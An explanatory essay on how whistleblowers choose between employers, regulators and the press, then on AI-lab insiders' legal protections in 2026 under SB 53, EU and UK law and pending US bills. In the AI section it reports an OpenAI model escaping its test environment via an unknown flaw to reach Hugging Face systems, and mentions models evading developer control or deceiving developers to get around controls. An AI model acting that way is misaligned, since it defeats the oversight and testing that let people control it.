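The British Act comes closer to the ordinary idea of reporting inside first, because an internal report can help a later disclosure to the press qualify for protection. But a tribunal deciding whether the press disclosure was reasonable must consider what the employer did about the earlier report, or could have been expected to do, and whether the worker followed any procedure the employer had authorised. The two-line email on Monday would not count for much. The tribunal must also consider whom she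 told, so telling a careful health reporter might be easier to justify than telling a gossip site.

Under both systems, Joan's protection depends on what she reasonably believed when she acted, whereas newspaper readers may judge her by how the story turned out. Neither system requires her to have acted in good faith, though Britain did until Parliament removed that condition in 2013. Joan would keep her legal protection even if she held a grudge against her manager, but she could lose the sympathy of colleagues who found out about it. And as Savage and Hyde point out, "protection" in Britain means that she can sue for damages after her employer has punished her. By then, those colleagues will already have made up their minds.

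An internal report can help Joan's reputation only if people learn that she made it. Managers may say that nobody raised the problem, and if she only mentioned it in a corridor, she has nothing to show a reporter. If she reports through an official channel under the European Union's rules, she should receive an acknowledgement within seven days and can keep a dated copy.

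## What a regulator and a newspaper each add to a claim

A dated acknowledgement from the compliance office would prove that Joan reported the missing test, but not that her team skipped it. Most people who hear the accusation will never see the test file, so they have to rely on whoever checked it. Regulators and newspapers check in different ways.

### What each can check

If the authority that licenses medical devices takes up Joan's report and has the usual legal powers, its inspectors can demand the raw test logs, see who edited them and when, and interview the engineer who signed the certificate. The authority can then publish a finding that nobody tested the alarm. People have little need to trust Joan to believe that finding, because it comes from inspectors who have seen the company's records.

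But the inspection might take a year, and the law may forbid officials to discuss it in the meantime. They may also close the case without saying why. If nobody at the authority understands alarm software, its staff may accept a poor explanation. In *Who blows the whistle to the media, and why*, Callahan and Dworkin argued that American agencies had historically failed to respond meaningfully to whistleblowers, and that this included the Office of Special Counsel, which exists partly to receive their reports. One reason they gave is that legislators win no votes by overseeing agencies. Even so, regulators in the British advice-line files investigated more often than employers did.

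A reporter can't demand the logs, but she can ask Joan for copies, look for former colleagues, show the certificate to an independent engineer and put the accusation to the company. The company's reply is a useful check, because a company that has the test data has a strong reason to produce them before the story runs. All this might take two weeks.

Matthews writes in *Source Attribution and Perceptual Effects* that journalism textbooks insist on at least two reliable and independent sources for a fact, though practice may differ. A colleague who knows about the skipped test only because Joan mentioned it would not count as a second source. Matthews gives the example of the BBC journalist Andrew Gilligan, who reported in 2003 that the British government had falsified details in a briefing document on Iraq's military capabilities. He based the story on conversations with one unnamed source,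 whom the media later identified as the former weapons inspector David Kelly. Kelly died soon afterwards, official inquiries followed, and much of the public argument was about the reporting and the source's motives.

How much a published story or finding should change someone's mind depends on how often the recipient publishes false accusations as well as true ones. In an invented example, a regulator eventually upholds 30 of every 100 true accusations and 2 of every 100 false ones. A newspaper prints 60 of the true ones and 12 of the false. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is:

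odds after publication = odds before × (share of true accusations published / share of false ones published)

Someone who began with even odds should then consider the accusation 94 per cent likely to be true after a regulator's finding (15 to 1) and 83 per cent likely after a newspaper story (5 to 1). The finding is more convincing, but true accusations get one only half as often as they get a newspaper story. If people know that Joan complained and the regulator publishes nothing, they should lower their estimate only to about 42 per cent, because this regulator usually publishes nothing about true accusations either.

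A newspaper can also use the regulator's work. *Audience perceptions of government documents as news sources*, summarised in the Brechner Center's *Study* (2025), reports an experiment in which 1,210 US residents judged news stories about bridge safety, food recalls and water quality. Participants found the stories more credible and informative when the source was public records obtained through freedom of information requests than when it was academic experts or social media, or when no source was cited. Stories citing social media did no better than stories with no source. An inspection report on Joan's pumps would be a public record of this kind, but the experiment didn't test leaked documents, such as emails she took from the company.

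### Sources without names

Newspapers often protect a source by leaving out the name, and most Americans accept this within limits. In Pew Research Center's *Most Americans see a place for anonymous sources in news stories* (2020), a survey of 10,300 adults, 67 per cent said anonymous sources were acceptable only in special cases, 15 per cent said they were always acceptable and 18 per cent said they never were. Sixty-eight per cent said an anonymous source has at least some influence on whether they find a story credible. Thirty-one per cent of Republicans said it has a great deal of influence, compared with 13 per cent of Democrats.

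Experiments have mostly found smaller effects than these answers suggest. Matthews reviews several, including one by Smith (2007) in which readers found a whistleblowing story about equally credible whether or not it named its sources. Two older experiments also found no difference, while a third found that the effect depended on the type of story. Duncan, Culver and colleagues varied whether a political story named its source, whether it quoted the source directly, and how the source was connected to the politics of the story. Each change had little or no effect by itself, but certain combinations affected credibility.

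People who answer a general question about anonymous sources may think of political gossip. Pew's survey took place while Americans were arguing about an anonymous official whose book attacked President Trump. Readers of an actual article can also consider things such as the details of the accusation and the company's reply, and some may not notice that the source is unnamed.

Matthews's own experiment suggests that readers' general trust in the news matters more than whom a story cites. He gave each of 147 students one of four versions of a story about a police raid, with the key information attributed to security officials, the government, the police or nobody in particular. Average believability ranged only from 2.86 to 3.06 on a five-point scale, though with about 37 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a third of a point. Students who generally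 trusted broadcast and online news more also found the story more believable (a correlation of 0.41).

### Anonymous people who answer questions

Callahan and Dworkin give three reasons, taken from Near and Miceli, why anonymous whistleblowers may achieve less. The whistleblowers seem unwilling to face the people they accuse, they lose any standing they had as colleagues, and nobody can ask them for more information. Software that lets an anonymous person exchange messages with an investigator solves the third problem.

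In *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, Young, Courtney and colleagues (2020) tested whether two-way messaging makes anonymous whistleblowers more credible. Investigators found anonymous whistleblowers less credible than named ones when the report was one-way, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the two sides could exchange messages.

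*The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system* (Young, 2015), an earlier version of the study, gives the details. In it, 301 professionals, recruited mainly through associations of compliance officers, accountants, auditors and fraud examiners, read messages from an accountant who said the chief executive wanted to backdate about $2 million of sales. The accountant either gave a name or stayed anonymous, and the number of messages and amount of information also varied. Participants rated credibility from 0 to 100.

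| What the accountant sent | Anonymous | Named | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the information, then silence | 72.7 | 78.3 | 5.6 |
| All the information, then a reply with nothing new | 78.5 | 77.5 | −1.0 |
| Half the information, then the other half, then a reply with nothing new | 73.8 | 81.0 | 7.2 |
| Half the information, then a reply with nothing new | 71.9 | 76.9 | 5.0 |
| Half the information, then silence | 64.7 | 80.5 | 15.9 |

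The dissertation reports an overall gap of more than 32 points, but that figure is the sum of all five gaps, which average 6.5 points.

Anonymity lowered the score by 10.7 points on average when the accountant never replied, and by 3.7 points when the accountant did. The smaller drop has a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way, so it could be chance, but a modest effect may remain. The evidence that replying reduces the drop is suggestive rather than firm, because a difference this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time if replies had no effect.

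Anonymous people who gave only part of the story and then went silent received the lowest ratings. Named people who did the same were not rated lower for it, perhaps because an investigator could go and find them. The lower ratings didn't affect how much participants would spend on an inquiry. Out of a budget of $100,000, they allocated about $60,400 to investigating anonymous reports and $60,900 to investigating named ones.

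All these participants were judging an internal report, and most had relevant professional training. If the result carries over to journalists, Joan could stay anonymous without losing much credibility with a reporter, as long as she keeps answering questions. A newspaper's readers can't question her themselves. Trusting News' *If you're changing practices around naming sources, tell your audience* advises newsrooms to explain why they withheld a name and how they checked the information, which at least lets readers know that someone questioned the source.

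### Whose word people take

Readers who can't question Joan must decide whether to trust the newspaper, and in the United States that trust depends heavily on party. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 28 per cent of adults had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The share was 51 per cent among Democrats, 27 per cent among independents and 8 per cent among Republicans (Semafor, *Americans' trust in media hits new low, poll finds*, 2025). By September 2026 the overall figure was 33 per cent, with Democrats at 50 and Republicans at 22 (Sara Fischer, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, 2026).

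The gap between the parties therefore fell from 43 points to 28 in a year. It is also wider among the oldest adults than the youngest. In Gallup data for 2023 to 2025, 69 per cent of Democrats aged 65 and over trusted the media, compared with 38 per cent of those under 30. Among Republicans, no more than 17 per cent of any age group did.

Pew's figures are much higher than Gallup's. *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 62 per cent of adults had a lot of or some trust in information from national news organisations in September 2026, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. Trust rose in both parties. The two polls don't contradict each other, because "some trust" is an easier standard to meet than Gallup's.

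Trust in government, by contrast, has fallen. In October 2026, Gallup found record-low trust in the federal government's handling of domestic and international problems, and in each of its three branches (Jones, 2026, *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths*). But people who distrust "the government" may still trust the agency that inspects pumps. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) found that Americans viewed eight of 12 federal agencies more favourably than unfavourably, and were especially positive about the National Weather Service. Americans also generally trust the federal government more when their own party holds the presidency, so a regulator's finding might persuade different people after an election.

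Joan's choice of newspaper may matter as much as her decision to call one. Gallup and Knight Foundation's *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018) found that the name of the outlet strongly influenced how much people trusted an article, especially among partisans. PsyPost's *A newsroom's political makeup affects public trust, study finds* describes an experiment in which Democrats distrusted a newsroom with a conservative majority and Republicans distrusted one with a liberal majority. Neither group trusted a newsroom on its own side more than a balanced one. If that holds for real newspapers, Joan would lose some readers' trust by choosing a partisan paper and gain no extra trust from the rest.

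Politics can also affect what readers want to know about an accusation. Duncan, Perryman and Shaughnessy (2021), in *Same Scandal, Different Standards*, gave 591 people news about a whistleblower scandal. Participants' ideology, combined with who published the story and whom it accused, affected which details they thought journalists should reveal. An explanation from the editors could change their views. But only 239 participants passed the checks on whether they had taken in the story's details, so the result needs repeating.

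The same disclosure may therefore gain credibility with one audience and lose it with another. In the invented example, a reader who thinks the newspaper prints 60 of every 100 true accusations and 12 of every 100 false ones should put the chance that the accusation is true at 83 per cent. A reader who thinks the newspaper is as likely to print a false accusation against a company as a true one stays at 50 per cent after reading the article, but might reach 94 per cent if the device regulator published the same facts. Someone who thinks the industry controls the regulator could find the newspaper more convincing.

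This is an inference from separate findings about trust, because none of these experiments presented the same accusation as a regulator's finding to some people and as a newspaper story to others, then compared belief by party. The earlier result that conservatives trusted whistleblowers more than official sources is a reason for caution, because a conservative reader may distrust the newspaper and still believe Joan.

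### Who goes to the press, and what it achieves

The lower character ratings for press disclosures in the German experiments suggest that observers are suspicious of people who go to the press. Sissela Bok warned that "the disappointed, the incompetent, the malicious and the paranoid" too often rush to accuse people in public. Callahan and Dworkin compared whistleblowers who had gone to the media with those who hadn't, using the 1980 survey of federal employees and a second set of federal cases.

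The researchers expected people who went to the press to be junior staff with little power, but the evidence was mixed. In the survey, these whistleblowers seemed less likely to write performance appraisals of other employees. In the second set of cases, however, they did less routine work and were more likely to hold positions that the flow of work depended on.

Whistleblowers who went to the media differed more consistently from the others in whom they accused, and were significantly more likely to implicate top management. They were also more afraid of retaliation from above. Nearly 96 per cent had little or no confidence that managers above their own supervisor would refrain from retaliating, compared with nearly 80 per cent of the others. People with that fear have a reason other than malice to go to a newspaper.

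Callahan and Dworkin concluded that none of the differences justified the law's hostility to press disclosures. But they relied on earlier research for the claim that media whistleblowers have the same motives as others, so their own data can't rule out bad motives. They also made dozens of comparisons, so a few of the differences could be due to chance.

The data also don't show whether going to the press brought change, only how internal reports turned out and why people chose the media. Callahan and Dworkin base their case for the press on incentives. Bad publicity can hurt a company's sales, credit, recruitment and staff morale, so managers have reason to fix a problem once it is in the news, or to avoid it beforehand. Richard Boyle's case at the Australian Taxation Office fits this argument.

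Grady College's *Whistleblowers losing faith in media impact* describes research by Karin Assmann in which whistleblowers said they had once believed news stories would bring accountability and change, but thought the media's reach had shrunk as people turned from the evening news to YouTube and push notifications. These whistleblowers may have been disappointed by their own cases, and a story can still reach a regulator or a hospital buyer without a large audience.

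### Filing a complaint and then calling a reporter

Joan could also use both routes. If she files a complaint with the regulator and then shows it to a reporter, the article can describe a formal accusation, which readers have more reason to believe because knowingly lying to a public authority is often a crime. The reporter can check the story before the inspectors visit, and the regulator may work faster if hospitals are calling to ask about the pumps. If the regulator later publishes a finding, it may convince readers who never trusted the newspaper.

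A complaint is only an accusation, but a headline saying that the regulator has received one about the pumps can sound like confirmation, even though nobody there has opened a file. If inspectors later clear the company, readers may feel that Joan and the newspaper misled them.

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, went to both the press and a regulator in 2021. She copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and gave material to the *Wall Street Journal*. Her lawyers filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what American companies tell investors. The newspaper began publishing in September without naming her. She identified herself on television on 3 October and testified before a Senate subcommittee two days later.

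By then the public had read about Facebook's own research on how Instagram affected teenagers, long before any agency could have ruled on the complaints. The company disputed what the research meant but couldn't plausibly say Haugen had invented the research. Her case can't show how much the complaints added to her credibility, because the documents, the interview and the testimony all became public within a few weeks.

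Whether a whistleblower goes to a regulator or the press first can affect money as well as evidence. In *Talking to the press*, the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto warns that American whistleblowers who contact the media first often risk losing a financial reward. The firm represents people who claim such rewards, so it benefits if they see a lawyer first. The rules also differ between laws. According to Callahan and Dworkin, the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the federal government, specifically allowed someone to tell the media first and sue afterwards.

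The inspectors' visit gives Joan a stronger reason to think about whether the inspection or the article should come first. The inspectors may need to copy the test logs before anyone at the company knows they are interested. An article the week before would give whoever signed the certificate time to alter the files, so she might ask the reporter to wait until after the visit.

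## Where an AI lab insider can report in 2026

Joan can write to the authority that licenses medical devices because the law requires companies to test infusion pumps and gives that authority power to check. In a second invented case, Owen trains models at a large AI company in San Francisco. He learns that, because the launch date was near, colleagues cut short a test of whether a new model can break out of the closed computer environment where they evaluate it. No American law specifically requires that test. Owen can still report this, but most of the people he could tell have some other main job, and the law protects him only if he tells certain ones.

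### When the danger breaks no law

Whistleblower laws for private companies mostly protect people who report violations of the law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes a patchwork of state laws that may protect an AI whistleblower who reports fraud, theft or other violations of existing state law. Cutting Owen's test short may have been legal, in which case these laws might not protect someone who reported it.

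In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It used a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees.

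Trade secret law has a similar gap. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, Owen can safely give a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Owen's credibility therefore matters more than Joan's. Inspectors can check her claim against the company's records, but Owen is asking people to believe a forecast about what a model might do, and his employer has experts who may disagree with him. Even an official who fully believes him may have no power to order a new test.

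The table compares how the main laws treat such dangers. The last row describes a bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover a danger that breaks no rule? | Outside recipients | Press disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the most serious AI risks | Only a catastrophic one | State Attorney General, federal authorities | Not protected |
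| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | Yes, if it is substantial and specific | Public bodies, including legislators | Not protected |
| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and others | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules | AI Office, national authorities | Protected on conditions |
| UK, Employment Rights Act | Workers | Yes, if it endangers someone's health or safety | Listed regulators | Protected on conditions |
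| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees, contractors | Yes, if it is substantial and specific | Federal agencies, Congress | Not protected |

### California's Attorney General

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American law with whistleblower rules written for companies like Owen's. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), forbids these companies to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also forbids them to use contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk".

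A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Owen is concerned about the last of these, but the risk doesn't meet the definition if the worst he can reasonably foresee is $300 million of damage.

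Owen may not be a covered employee either. The term means an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Lena clearly qualifies because she designed the escape test. Owen trains models, and a court would have to decide whether fixing a model's bad behaviour counts as addressing such risks. A contractor who ran the test would not qualify.

Owen may also be protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a violation to a government agency. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. If Owen's company promised in its framework to complete the escape test, cutting the test short was a violation, and he can report it. If the framework doesn't mention the test, he can probably report only a danger, not a violation. His protection under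 the general law may therefore depend on what his employer wrote in the framework. The employer can change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

Owen also needs to know whether SB 53 covers his company. The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), by the think tank Institute for Law & AI, counted only two publicly known developers above the computing threshold in January 2026, xAI and OpenAI. Only OpenAI also met the revenue test. More companies have probably passed the threshold since, but they don't always publish how much computing power they use.

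If the company fires Lena after she reports, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask a court to block the dismissal while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking up.

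The Attorney General is better able to punish a violation than to deal with a danger. The office can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework or making false statements about catastrophic risk, and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If Lena reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule, SB 53 protects her but gives the Attorney General no new power to stop the danger. The office may pass her report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency.

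The public may never hear about Lena's report. Reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't use that law to get a copy. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish yearly figures on the reports the office has reviewed, without names. This protects Lena's confidentiality but gives her no public finding to convince people who doubt her.

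Owen could also use the public reporting system at the state's Office of Emergency Services. It takes reports of "critical safety incidents", which mostly means harm that has already happened. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The office must review reports from companies but can choose whether to review those from the public.

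The narrow definition of a covered employee was added late in the bill's passage. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), amendments on 5 September 2025 gave the bill nearly its final form, eight days before the legislature finished work on it. Earlier versions had included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

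"Illusion" seems too strong for Lena, who has a favourable burden of proof and several people she can safely tell. It is fairer for Owen. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) also criticises the law but welcomes the secure channel for concerns and the duty to tell employees about their rights. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch argue that the protections aren't good enough as written but that the state could greatly improve them by how it interprets the law. One way would be to read "addressing risk" broadly.

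Journalists are not on the list of recipients. Lena can call a newspaper without violating SB 53, but the law doesn't stop her company from firing her for it or enforcing a confidentiality agreement.

### New York, Brussels and London

Owen would have a simpler case if he worked in New York, which Sayidali and colleagues name as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of legal violations. New York's general whistleblower law covers any activity that an employee reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. He would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell his employer before telling a public body, but not if he reasonably feared an imminent and serious danger or the destruction of evidence.

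New York has been less clear about which public body should investigate. Its law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027, with a new office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Until then, Owen could choose among legally acceptable agencies, most of which know little about AI.

The European Union has come closest to creating a dedicated recipient for these reports. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models. In November 2025 the office opened an online tool that lets people report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. This may help their credibility as well as their safety, since anonymous whistleblowers seem to lose less credibility when they keep replying.

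For the tool's first eight months, the Whistleblower Directive did not protect people who used it to report only a breach of the AI Act. The directive has covered such breaches since 2 August 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the AI Act mainly concerned the rules for high-risk systems and did not change this date.

The AI Office can also act on a report. Since the same date it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so a company that ignores a serious danger may be breaking the law. An insider who reports such a danger may therefore also be reporting a violation, even without a special whistleblower rule.

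This would probably not help Owen much in San Francisco. He could send the AI Office a report about a model that his company sells in Europe, and officials could act on it. But he would have trouble using a European law to win back a job in California. A colleague in the company's Dublin office could rely on the law much more safely.

In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, whistleblowing law covers dangers to health or safety whether or not they break a rule. But in 2025 the government's list of regulators didn't include its own AI Security Institute, which has some of the best technical staff for judging warnings about such dangers. A worker who told the institute would therefore generally have to meet the stricter conditions for a press disclosure, although a tribunal would probably find the institute a more reasonable choice than a newspaper.

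The Health and Safety Executive is on the list, and its remit includes dangers to the public from people's work. An AI insider could argue that this covers a dangerous model. The Executive's inspectors are used to inspecting scaffolding and chemical plants, so they would need outside help to check whether the model is dangerous.

### What Congress might change

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect reports of AI-related violations of federal law and of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that the bill also covers "AI security vulnerabilities", and that without such a law AI employees may have no protection because the misconduct they want to report may not be illegal. LawAI considers the protection for warnings of danger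 the most important part of the bill.

Under this bill, Owen would no longer have to prove that he is responsible for safety or that more than 50 people might die. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, proposes broader protections in its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026). The amendments would cover reports about violations of state AI laws, because states are passing such laws faster than Congress. They would also protect employees who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break the law, and would extend protection beyond employees and contractors to anyone a company has granted access.

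In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. A discussion draft of a much larger bill appeared the same month. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the 269-page draft would require developers to disclose information about their models and obtain a kind of outside audit, and would ban them from retaliating against whistleblowers. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

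*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In a letter published by ARI (2026) the day before, a coalition asked the Senate for binding safety standards and independent evaluations as a minimum. The coalition listed whistleblower protection among other measures that deserve attention, so even groups worried about catastrophic risks were prepared to accept a first law without that protection.

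By December attention had moved to three other proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None is law. The comparison doesn't mention whistleblowers, and neither does the sponsors' announcement of SAFE AI, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The bills may still contain whistleblower provisions, since summaries often leave provisions out.

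These three bills could still help insiders a good deal. SAFE AI would require models to meet government safety standards, so a company that skipped a required test would be breaking the law. Owen would then be in much the same position as Joan, with a violation to report and an authority able to check it. But most of the measures would take 18 months to come into effect, and he would still need protection from retaliation.

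Whistleblower protection isn't especially controversial, so controversy doesn't explain the lack of progress. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that some prominent opponents of California's earlier, vetoed AI safety bill approved of SB 53 when it was mainly about whistleblowers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of the governor who vetoed the earlier bill, also treats whistleblower protection as a key way to make the industry more transparent.

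### Agencies with another main job

Until Congress acts, some insiders can turn a safety concern into a complaint that an existing agency handles. If Owen's company told investors that every model completes a full escape test before launch, he could report that statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as misleading. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that AI employees can seek protection under the Dodd-Frank Act when their company breaks securities laws while marketing its technology or seeking investors.

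The SEC can demand documents, and it pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of large penalties. The federal AI whistleblower bill would not pay them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so Owen couldn't use it if he told only his manager. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports of securities fraud, but mainly at publicly traded companies.

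A complaint to the SEC also changes the accusation to one of misleading investors, and the SEC could settle the case without deciding whether the model is dangerous. The public may find a headline about securities fraud easier to believe than one about a model that escapes, since regulators prove fraud fairly often. But if the company told investors the truth about a weak test, it can announce that the SEC found nothing wrong.

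The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which deals with deceptive and unfair business practices, could play a similar role. In October 2026, three members of Congress introduced a bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the FTC's jurisdiction (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). The bill would give Owen another possible place to report, though "wrongdoing" may again exclude dangers that are legal.

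Attorneys general outside California can use consumer protection laws against companies that mislead customers about safety. Delaware's attorney general has a more direct interest in OpenAI. Before the company restructured in 2025, that office and California's negotiated conditions that included a safety committee with power to halt a release. An OpenAI employee who knew that managers were ignoring the committee would have something specific to report to either office.

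An insider can report any concern to a member of Congress, even if the conduct is legal. Members can publicise a warning that no agency has the power to act on, and congressional committees can hold hearings and demand documents. Members can't inspect a model themselves, and a private-sector employee who speaks to them is generally protected only if the subject falls under a particular law, such as securities fraud under Sarbanes-Oxley. Observers may also see a disclosure to a politician as partisan, especially if the politician announces it at a hearing.

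The US government's AI testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. They could probably understand Owen's evidence faster than anyone at the SEC, but the center has mostly worked with companies through voluntary agreements. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to "a federal authority" without defining the term, so Lena could reasonably argue that the center counts. Owen, though, would be relying on the goodwill of an office whose access to models depends partly on good relations with his employer.

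### Inside the company

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers and violations internally. The company must send the person monthly updates on its investigation, so it needs a way to reply without knowing who they are. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

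Lena can use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore file a report that the company must investigate and still have no claim if managers identified and punished them. Managers might well be able to identify Lena, because perhaps only five people knew about the test.

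The labs had published policies before the law required a channel, and these differ in what they invite people to report.

| Company and document | What staff can report | Notable promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) and *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Breaches of law or company policy, including the safety framework | Anonymous hotline; staff may go to government agencies |
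| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024 version) | Possible breaches of its safety policy | Anonymous reports; no non-disparagement clauses that would stop people raising safety concerns publicly |
| Google, *Code of Conduct* | Possible breaches of the code, company policy or law | Helpline; no retaliation |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (2025) | Imminent threats to public safety | Staff may raise them with government agencies |

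Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement clauses is unusual because it concerns speaking in public, which American statutes barely protect. The promise is narrower than permission to talk to the press, because an employee could criticise the company's approach to safety but might still breach a confidentiality agreement by giving journalists test results.

xAI's wording covers a danger whether or not it breaks a rule, but only if it is imminent, and a model that might escape next year probably isn't. The policies at the other companies have more to say about breaches. If Owen's company never promised to finish the escape test, an investigator could correctly conclude that nobody broke the policy and close the case. He would then have used the proper channel without getting anyone to consider whether the model was safe.

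A company's board can consider that question, because directors don't need a violation before they delay a launch. OpenAI's safety committee can hold back a release until the company deals with the committee's concerns. Boards can also see everything the company has, but they depend on managers for most of their information and answer to investors who may want the launch to go ahead. A report to the board is still an internal report, so its findings will usually stay private, and people who distrust the company will have little reason to trust its directors.

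Since late 2026, some insiders have worked alongside outside experts. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

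More companies may soon have similar outsiders. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

For an accusation like Owen's, an embedded evaluator could be the most useful person to convince. She may be able to look at the test records, and she understands them. If she then published a finding that the company had cut the test short, readers wouldn't need to trust Owen or even know that he exists. But her agreement with the company may not cover that test, and she can't force anyone to show her anything. Some observers will also doubt an evaluator whose access the company can withdraw.

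Owen would be taking a legal risk by telling the nonprofit's evaluator, because she isn't a federal authority, the Attorney General or his manager, and so isn't a protected recipient under SB 53. If the company has told staff to cooperate with evaluators, answering her questions should be safe, but volunteering documents on another subject might not be. SB 53 wouldn't protect the evaluator either if she found something alarming herself, because it covers only employees. AIWI's proposal to protect everyone with access would probably cover her.

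### What an AI whistleblower office would need

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, propose a single office to receive and investigate reports from the whole AI industry. To find out what might persuade people to use it, they studied a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They recorded 58 details about each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work.

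Half of these whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation and half outside, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to someone outside. The British advice-line callers also shifted towards outside reporting, though far fewer of them started there. Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 certainly suffered retaliation and the record was unclear for up to three more, which puts the share between 57 and 67 per cent. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent.

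These are famous people whose reports succeeded, so Owen can't use the percentages to judge what is likely to happen to him. The bias is obvious in the figures for anonymity, which only four of the 30 sought. Beri and Baker accept that someone who stays anonymous is less likely to become well known. The sample also can't show whether one route worked better than another, because it contains no failures.

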